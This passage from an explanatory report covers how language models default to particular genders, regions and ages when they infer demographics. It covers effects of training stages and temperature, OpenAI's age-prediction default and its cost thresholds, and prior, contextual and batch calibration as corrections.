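Some defaults seem to appear mainly when a model finds no useful cue. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) had seven open models infer singers' gender and ethnicity from song lyrics, with ethnicity defined as one of six world regions. They collected 10,808 songs and drew samples in which every region was equally common. The best model identified the region 44% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

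Most of the models answered "North America" too often, and more so when they rated the lyrics as having few cultural references (a correlation of −0.31). The researchers suggest that models choose North America unless there is a clear reason to choose another region. The results for Hayley Westenra, a singer from New Zealand, fit this explanation. The models chose Oceania 9% of the time across her songs, but 90% of the time for one that names a place in New Zealand.

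A developer's country is a poor guide to its model's default region. The researchers chose models from China, the United States and Europe to test whether the two were linked. DeepSeek's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, leaned toward Asia, but its 7-billion-parameter model leaned toward North America, as did models from Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

The small DeepSeek model also performed worst, which may partly explain its lean toward Asia. It labeled a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba as Asian, but its explanation referred to African American history.

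The common default could arise because much of the training text is North American. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't retrain any models and the developers haven't fully disclosed their training data. The researchers also translated all non-English lyrics into English, which could have removed clues to a singer's origin, although their checks suggest that translation changed the results little.

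For gender, three of the models answered "woman" too often, the opposite of what the pronoun counts predict. One possible reason is that they misread cues. Google's Gemma attributed Eminem's "Beautiful Pain" to a woman because it associated emotional vulnerability with female songwriters. The song also includes verses by the female singer Sia, though, so the model may have responded to a real cue.

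### Round numbers and favored options

Age estimates provide the clearest evidence that models have habitual answers. The most common answers in Elobaid's tests of voices and faces included 20, 25, 30, 35, 45 and 60, all multiples of five. People's real ages don't cluster this way. But a preference for round numbers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's most common answer for younger speakers changed from 35 to 20 when the recordings changed.

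The order of the options has a less consistent effect. Audio Flamingo 3 favored the first option, but Voxtral and the models in *DAIQ* sometimes favored the second.

Models also use some parts of a rating scale more than others. Wan and colleagues asked 16 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a certain physical feature. The models mostly chose ratings from 3 to 5 and gave 6 or 7 less often than people did. Their ratings could therefore make a strong association look weak.

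Reversing the options or replacing the input with random words would show how much of a default comes from the model's habits rather than the input. Contextual calibration, a method for correcting a model's answers, uses a similar test with empty or meaningless input.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and avoid harmful ones. Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through three such stages. At each stage, they had the model write stories about workers in 15 occupations and recorded how often the worker was a woman:

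| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a woman, relative to the pretrained model (95% range) | Share of women, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 2.31 times (1.72–3.11) | 70% |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times (1.65–4.65) | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with answers a program can check | 3.14 times (2.14–4.62) | 76% |

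The largest increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The later increases are small compared with the uncertainty, so they may be due to chance. A change in the prompt could account for part of the first increase, because the pretrained model received a passage to continue and the later versions received an instruction.

Stereotypes about jobs persisted throughout training. After accounting for the training stage, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than one-hundredth of those for an artist. Later training seems to have added women to most occupations without removing the differences between occupations.

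It is less clear what in the training caused the change. Gadhia and colleagues consider the 7.7% surplus of female words in the fine-tuning data too small to explain it, but the contrast with the pretraining text may matter more than the surplus. If the pretraining text resembled the Pile, which has 2.4 uses of "he" for each "she", the odds of a female word would be about 2.6 times as high in the fine-tuning data, close to the increase in the stories.

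This account has problems too. The researchers did not count words in the pretraining text, and most mentions of the occupations in the fine-tuning data were male. The pretrained OLMo 3 already gave women a larger share than US workforce figures do in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, which would be unexpected if it had learned from text dominated by men.

The older OLMo 7B also changed direction. The pretrained model leaned male, but Thaler and colleagues found that the final version overrepresented women in most occupations. This happened even though 61% of the gendered associations with occupations in its training example answers were male. In the preference data, both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned male.

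Preference training could still have pushed the model toward women. It makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so the differences between them affect the model more than what they share. The imbalance toward men averaged 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference led the model to write about women more often. Retraining the model on accepted and rejected answers with equal imbalances would test this.

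Comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a training stage gives causal evidence about the effect of the stage as a whole. It doesn't show which examples or instructions were responsible.

Later training doesn't explain every male default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and found that the female lean faded in the late layers of both. It faded less in the pretrained version, so later training may have strengthened the pattern but probably didn't create it.

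Abstaining seems to depend more on later training. In the study of physical features, refusals came almost entirely from instruction-tuned open models and Gemini 3 Flash. The pretrained versions of the open models hardly ever refused. Most refusals concerned non-binary people. Some refusals took the form of the lowest rating, 1, and could therefore be mistaken for a judgment that a feature was very unlikely.

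### Returning only the top answer

OLMo 3's female default depended strongly on temperature. Estimates by Gadhia and colleagues imply that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the odds that a story featured a woman by about 60%. If women appeared in 75% of the stories about an occupation at 0.2, they would appear in about 54% at 1.0.

With the older OLMo model, by contrast, Thaler and colleagues tried four ways of drawing words at random, and the choice had almost no effect on the share of women. The pretrained model leaned male even at a temperature of 1.0, where it drew words in proportion to their probabilities, so always choosing the most probable word can't have caused that lean. But the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, so they did not test how much stronger the default would become if the model always chose its top answer.

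The guesses in *DAIQ* also barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, which suggests that the models gave one answer a much higher probability than the others. The rule may matter more for ages, because Gemini may have given "35" only a slightly higher probability than other answers. Recording the probabilities would show whether it did.

### Do people have the same defaults?

A male default resembles the human tendency to treat a man as the typical person, for which Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite decades of research. Beliefs about someone's gender also affect how people interpret that person's emotions. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which observers described an infant's reaction as anger when they believed the child was a boy, and as fear when they believed it was a girl.

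People don't always default to men, though. On average, the American participants in the study by Wan and colleagues associated the physical descriptions more with women than with men. This may be because of which descriptions the researchers chose, or because people comment on women's appearance more than men's. Participants rated what someone would be likely to say, which can differ from their own beliefs.

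The models partly reproduced people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 matched them best, with an average correlation of 0.67, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.17. Most models agreed with people less about men than about women or non-binary people. Learning from human writing therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will share human associations. Instruction tuning generally brought the size of the models' ratings closer to people's, but it didn't consistently improve how they ranked the descriptions.

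The male default also doesn't match the people who use chatbots. When GPT-4.1 Mini output a gender for the neutral questions in *DAIQ*, the label was "male" 75% of the time. OpenAI estimated from first names that the masculine share of ChatGPT users was 63% in January 2024 and 48% in July 2025.

### How far "the most common category" explains the defaults

Training text explains gender defaults best in the pretrained OLMo 7B, where the most common gender in the text about a job usually matched the model's output. It explains less about finished chatbots, because later training can move their defaults away from the patterns in that text. Later training might be why Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often than "male" for neutral questions, but outsiders would need its pretrained version to check.

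Defaults in voice classification are harder to explain. Phi-4 Multimodal classified almost every man as female from his voice, even though "he" is more common than "she" in text. The same model recognized nearly all the men in one set of photographs, so a fixed preference for the word "female" can't be the reason. The cause is more likely to be how the model learned to process sound, but no experiment has isolated it.

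GPT-3.5 labeled too many straight writers as gay or bisexual. It may have misread cues, but the frequency of the words in text may also be a reason. People seldom mention in writing that someone is straight, so "gay" and "bisexual" may appear more often than the number of gay and bisexual people would suggest.

The drift toward "child" in template conversations may come from the probe that produced those labels and not from the chatbot.

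A reasonable first guess is that a pretrained model defaults to the gender most common in its training text, but this is a poor general rule for chatbots. Category frequency is also little help in predicting defaults for age or emotion. Models prefer round numbers when they estimate age, which limits the ages they choose, and three of the four models tested on Reddit comments used the largest emotion class, "neutral", too rarely.

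### A more decisive experiment

A stronger test would change how often women appear without changing the links between gender and jobs. Researchers could train several copies of an open model from the same saved point in pretraining. For some copies, they would edit the training text to raise the odds that a person is a woman by the same factor in every occupation. For others, they would keep the number of women the same but shuffle them among occupations. The edits would have to cover names and words such as "father" as well as pronouns. Extra copies trained on unedited text in different random orders would show how much the results vary by chance.

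The explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose the original text mentions two men for every woman and the edited text mentions two women for every man. If the model copies these frequencies, its odds of answering "female" to a neutral question should become about four times as high, while the difference between its answers for hairdressers and mechanics should stay the same. If stereotyped links determine its answers, shuffling should remove the difference between those jobs, and changing the totals should matter less.

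The researchers would then put each copy through the same later training twice, once with ordinary preference pairs and once with pairs whose accepted and rejected answers mention men and women equally often. At every stage, they would use neutral questions and random words, present the options in both orders and record the probability of each answer. If the preferred answer changed when the options were reversed, the default would come from their order. A default that appeared only after preference training would come from that training.

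*Pythia* and the method of Nadkarni and colleagues show that researchers can do most of this with open models. Only the developers could do it with a commercial chatbot. Results from small models might underestimate the effect in those chatbots, because swapping the pronouns in the *Pythia* experiment had the largest effects on the larger models.

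## Changing the default

A developer can replace a default without knowing what caused it. For example, when OpenAI built a system to estimate whether ChatGPT's users are under 18, it decided in advance how to treat people whose age was unclear.

### A default chosen on purpose

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would "default to the under-18 experience" when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025). Adults would then be able to prove their age.

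OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, adds the general topics a person talks about.

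OpenAI calls the system an "age prediction model" in its announcement but doesn't say whether it is a language model. Much simpler software could handle account age and hours of use, which are numbers, though a language model might identify the topics. The experiments on how chatbots guess age from writing may therefore reveal little about this system.

A prediction of "under 18" now has more consequences than it did at first. Since August 2026, it has moved the user into a teen version of ChatGPT, which restricts sexual and graphic content, steers homework questions towards guided study and lets a linked parent set hours when the teen can't use it (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

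If the system moves an adult into the teen version, they can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. If the user submits only a selfie, the new age is presumably also an estimate, based on their face.

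OpenAI gave no error rates in its launch announcement or on its help page. The best available figure comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (March 2026), which cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would affect about 12 million.

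That figure implies a recall of 88% for minors, but it doesn't show how many adults the system restricts by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom worried that appealing would put their privacy at risk. Even a low error rate would affect many adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 88 of them along with 5% of the 900 adults. It would put 133 people in teen mode, of whom 45, or about a third, would be adults.

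### How unequal costs move the threshold

OpenAI chose its default based on which error it considers worse. In *Teen safety freedom and privacy*, the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and accepts that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy.

A short calculation shows how such a judgment becomes a rule. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, a the cost of restricting an adult, and m the cost of treating a minor as an adult. Each choice then has an expected cost:

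treating the user as a minor: (1 − p) × a

treating the user as an adult: p × m

The first cost is lower when (1 − p) × a is less than p × m, which rearranges to:

p > a ÷ (a + m)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which means picking the more probable class. If treating a minor as an adult is 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting someone is a 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, probability that they are a minor.

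Suppose that 10% of users are minors. (ChatGPT's share may be close to this, if it has about 100 million weekly users under 18 and somewhat more than a billion in all.) A user who gives no evidence of age then has a 10% chance of being a minor, which is above the threshold. Among 100 such users, teen mode would restrict 90 adults, for a total harm of 90a, while adult mode would expose 10 minors, for a total harm of 10 × 19a, or 190a. The better default is therefore "minor", even though most users are adults.

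To reach adult mode, a user would need to show evidence more than 2.1 times as common among adults as among minors (19 ÷ 9). The default also depends on the share of minors. If only 4% of users were under 18, a user who gave no evidence would fall below the threshold and count as an adult.

An easy appeal lowers the threshold further because it reduces the harm of restricting an adult. If it halved that harm, m would be 38 times a and the threshold would fall to 2.6%. These harm values are invented, and OpenAI has published neither its own estimates nor the threshold it uses.

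The system may seldom use its stated default in practice. Testers for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds for the assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

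The stated age of 19 could explain part of this result. If every adult and a third of minors register with an adult age, a stated adult age lowers the probability that a user is a minor from 10% to just under 4%. That is below the 5% threshold, so "adult" would be the right default for these accounts.

The same rule can't explain why the accounts stayed there. From that starting point, evidence only 1.4 times as common among minors as among adults would raise the probability back above 5%, and repeatedly claiming to be 13 is surely stronger evidence than that. The chatbot itself took the claim into account. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that it answered one tester with a remark about how much people differ "at 13". The age predictor may not read such statements, may need more than a week of activity, or may use a much higher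 threshold. The test covered only a few new accounts, all in the San Francisco area, so it can't show how often the predictor misses real teenagers.

### Correcting the prior

A threshold can account for how serious each error is. If the problem is instead that the model's prior doesn't match the target population, a developer can use prior correction, provided the model gives a probability for each class. The developer multiplies each probability by that class's share of the target population, divides it by the model's prior for the class, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

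In the invented example with five writing cues, the model's prior was 25% female and 75% male, so a weak female cue gave a 40% probability of "female". If the target population is half women, the correction is:

female: 0.40 × 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80

male: 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40

The two numbers add up to 1.20, so the corrected probability of "female" is 0.80 ÷ 1.20, or 67%. The model now returns "female" on this cue. It doesn't need retraining, because the correction uses only probabilities the model already produced.

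The table shows what happens to everyone in the example. Recall counts people without a label as missed, and the last two columns give accuracy among the people who receive a label:

| Rule | Recall, women | Recall, men | Coverage | Accuracy if half are women | Accuracy if a quarter are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, 3 to 1 for male | 36% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 79.5% |
| Corrected to an even prior | 73% | 73% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
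| Corrected too far | 94% | 36% | 100% | 65% | 50.5% |
| Even prior, labels on strong cues only | 36% | 36% | 42% | 86% | 86% |

The third row shows why the developer has to measure the model's prior accurately. Here the developer believes that the model favors "male" by 9 to 1, when the true ratio is 3 to 1. The correction therefore makes the odds of "female" three times too high. This reverses the original bias, and the model labels everyone female except people with a strong male cue.

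Correcting to an even prior makes the model return "female" whenever its original probability for that class is above 25%. Treating a missed woman as three times as bad as a missed man gives the same threshold. Both changes produce the same labels, so telling which one a developer made requires the probabilities, which only prior correction changes. The probabilities should match how often the answers are right in the target population.

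In the last row, the classifier uses the even prior but answers only when someone shows a strong cue. Those cues appear in 42% of women and 42% of men, and they point to the right gender in 36 of 42 cases (86%). Among 100 people, the classifier makes 6 errors instead of 27, but gives 36 correct labels instead of 73.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missing label is compared with a wrong one. A guess from a strong cue is wrong one time in seven, and a guess from a weak cue one time in three. Answering only on strong cues is therefore the best policy if a missing label is between one-seventh and one-third as bad as a wrong one. If missing labels are worse than that, the classifier should also answer on weak cues.

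The order of the two changes matters because, with the original 3-to-1 prior, a rule that requires 80% confidence labels no one female, as the discussion of names showed. Correcting the prior first gives both groups the same coverage in this example.

### Estimating the prior from an empty input

Prior correction requires an estimate of the model's prior. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a simple way to get one, called contextual calibration. They replaced the input text in the prompt with a content-free string, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability the model gave each label. Dividing the model's later probabilities by these and rescaling them to sum to 1 removes the preference for certain labels that the model showed on the content-free string.

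*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes an empty input should make every label equally likely. This makes it prior correction with an even target. If the model gave "N/A" a 75% probability of being male, the method would produce the same results as the second row of the table.

Contextual calibration has worked poorly in recent tests on newer models. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families, write one word after another, and the other three fill in blanks over several passes. Each model was given eight labelled examples and then classified texts by sentiment or safety. In 45 of 86 combinations of model and label words, the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label, and contextual calibration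 fixed only 16 of these.

The empty input often showed which category a model preferred, but not the full strength of the preference. In the 38 most severe cases, Guo and Yuan measured how much of the total preference was already present with the empty input. The method never worked when this share was less than 55%, but it worked in four cases out of five when the share was at least 80%. The rest of the preference apparently arose only when the model processed a real text along with the examples, so subtracting the preference measured with "N/A" removed too little.

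Variations on the method did no better. Replacing "N/A" with random words also repaired 16 of the 45 cases. The 2025 paper on label length proposed a successor that adjusts for labels made of several word pieces, such as "toxic" ("tox" and "ic"). Guo and Yuan tried it on 15 cases of collapse, and it repaired none.

They also found that the choice of label words could create or remove a default. When the models labelled sentences "positive" or "negative", four of the five chose "positive" 88% to 91% of the time. When the same examples used "strong" and "weak" instead, all five models gave a fairly even mix of answers. A word's frequency in ordinary text did not predict which label a model would favor. Where one label word was at least two and a half times as common as the other, the model favored the more common word in 7 of 14 cases. A developer who wants to correct a prior should therefore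 measure it with the exact labels and prompt that the product will use.

Contextual calibration can also reduce accuracy and consistency when a model already works reasonably well. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B on five sets of reviews and social media posts. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, and the share of answers that changed when the researchers reversed the label order rose by 3.3 points. Combining the answers from both orders lowered accuracy by about 1 point, but it keeps the result from depending on a single arbitrary order.

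Neither study tested gender or age, so contextual calibration might work better for those. A good test case would be a neutral message that a model classifies as male with 94% probability. Many commercial chatbots can't be tested this way because they return an answer without its probabilities. Asking a chatbot to state its confidence is not a good substitute, since stated confidence did not predict accuracy well in the test with exam answers.

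### When the true mix is unknown

Batch calibration was the most successful method in Guo and Yuan's tests. It takes the log-odds of the two labels for each text in a batch and subtracts the batch average, so it compares the texts with one another instead of with an empty input. This restored balance between the labels in all 45 cases and good accuracy in 36.

Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds, which reflect both the model's preference and the true mix of people. The tests suited this method because half of the texts belonged to each class. On the invented population with three men to every woman, the method would label 43.5% of people female, when 25% are women, and accuracy would fall from 79.5% to 70.5%.

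Separating them requires outside information about the population, which developers often lack. OpenAI can estimate the gender mix of ChatGPT's users from their names, but a company that receives anonymous messages may have no similar information. The mix can also change within months, as it did among ChatGPT's users.

A developer who only needs a total can sometimes estimate the mix without correcting anyone's label. In the invented example, the model labels 13.5% of people female. If tests on people of known gender have shown that it labels 36% of women and 6% of men female, then:

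share of women = (13.5% − 6%) ÷ (36% − 6%) = 25%

This recovers the true share exactly, even though the model still misses most women. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If the model had labelled 14.5% of people female, the estimate would be 28.3%. The calculation also fails if the women in the new population write differently from those in the test.

Adjustments of this kind add no evidence about an individual. In the nine cases where batch calibration restored balance but not accuracy, the model's probabilities contained no usable information about the text, so the corrected labels were still mostly guesses.

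If the evidence stays the same, changing the default usually helps one group and hurts another. In the worked example, replacing the 3-to-1 prior with an even one doubles recall for women, but it yields 65 fewer correct labels per 1,000 people when three quarters of them are men. An organization might accept this loss to overlook fewer women, but it should count the men it will now mislabel. Both groups can gain only if the classifier gets better evidence.

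### Choosing not to classify

Asking people is often the most reliable way to learn their gender, age or feelings. Many products don't need this information. A chatbot can recommend a salary based on the job, and an email can greet a customer by name.

Age is harder to leave out where the law or the risk of harm requires treating people differently by age. Without classification, OpenAI would have to give everyone the same version of ChatGPT, and under the assumptions used above, that would be the teen version. Stated ages are unreliable too, since a 13-year-old can register as 19. Fowler wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before giving people access. Stronger checks would replace a guess with better evidence, but every adult would have to give up some privacy.

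The law sometimes decides whether a system may classify emotions. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban protects employees and students, so a call center may not use software to judge its workers' moods from their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from doing the same to its customers.

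It is less clear whether the ban covers text. The article containing the ban doesn't specify a kind of data, but elsewhere the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior, such as the face, the voice or a way of moving. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the same limit to the ban. Under this reading, an employer may not infer emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing, but the ban doesn't cover inferences from the words alone. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

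The Act treats gender and age differently from emotion. Its separate ban on using biometric data to infer certain traits, including race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, does not cover gender or age. An employer in the EU may therefore use software to estimate a worker's age from a recorded call, but not the worker's mood. If the employer transcribes the call and gives a language model only the text, the ban on inferring emotions apparently no longer applies, although data protection law still does.
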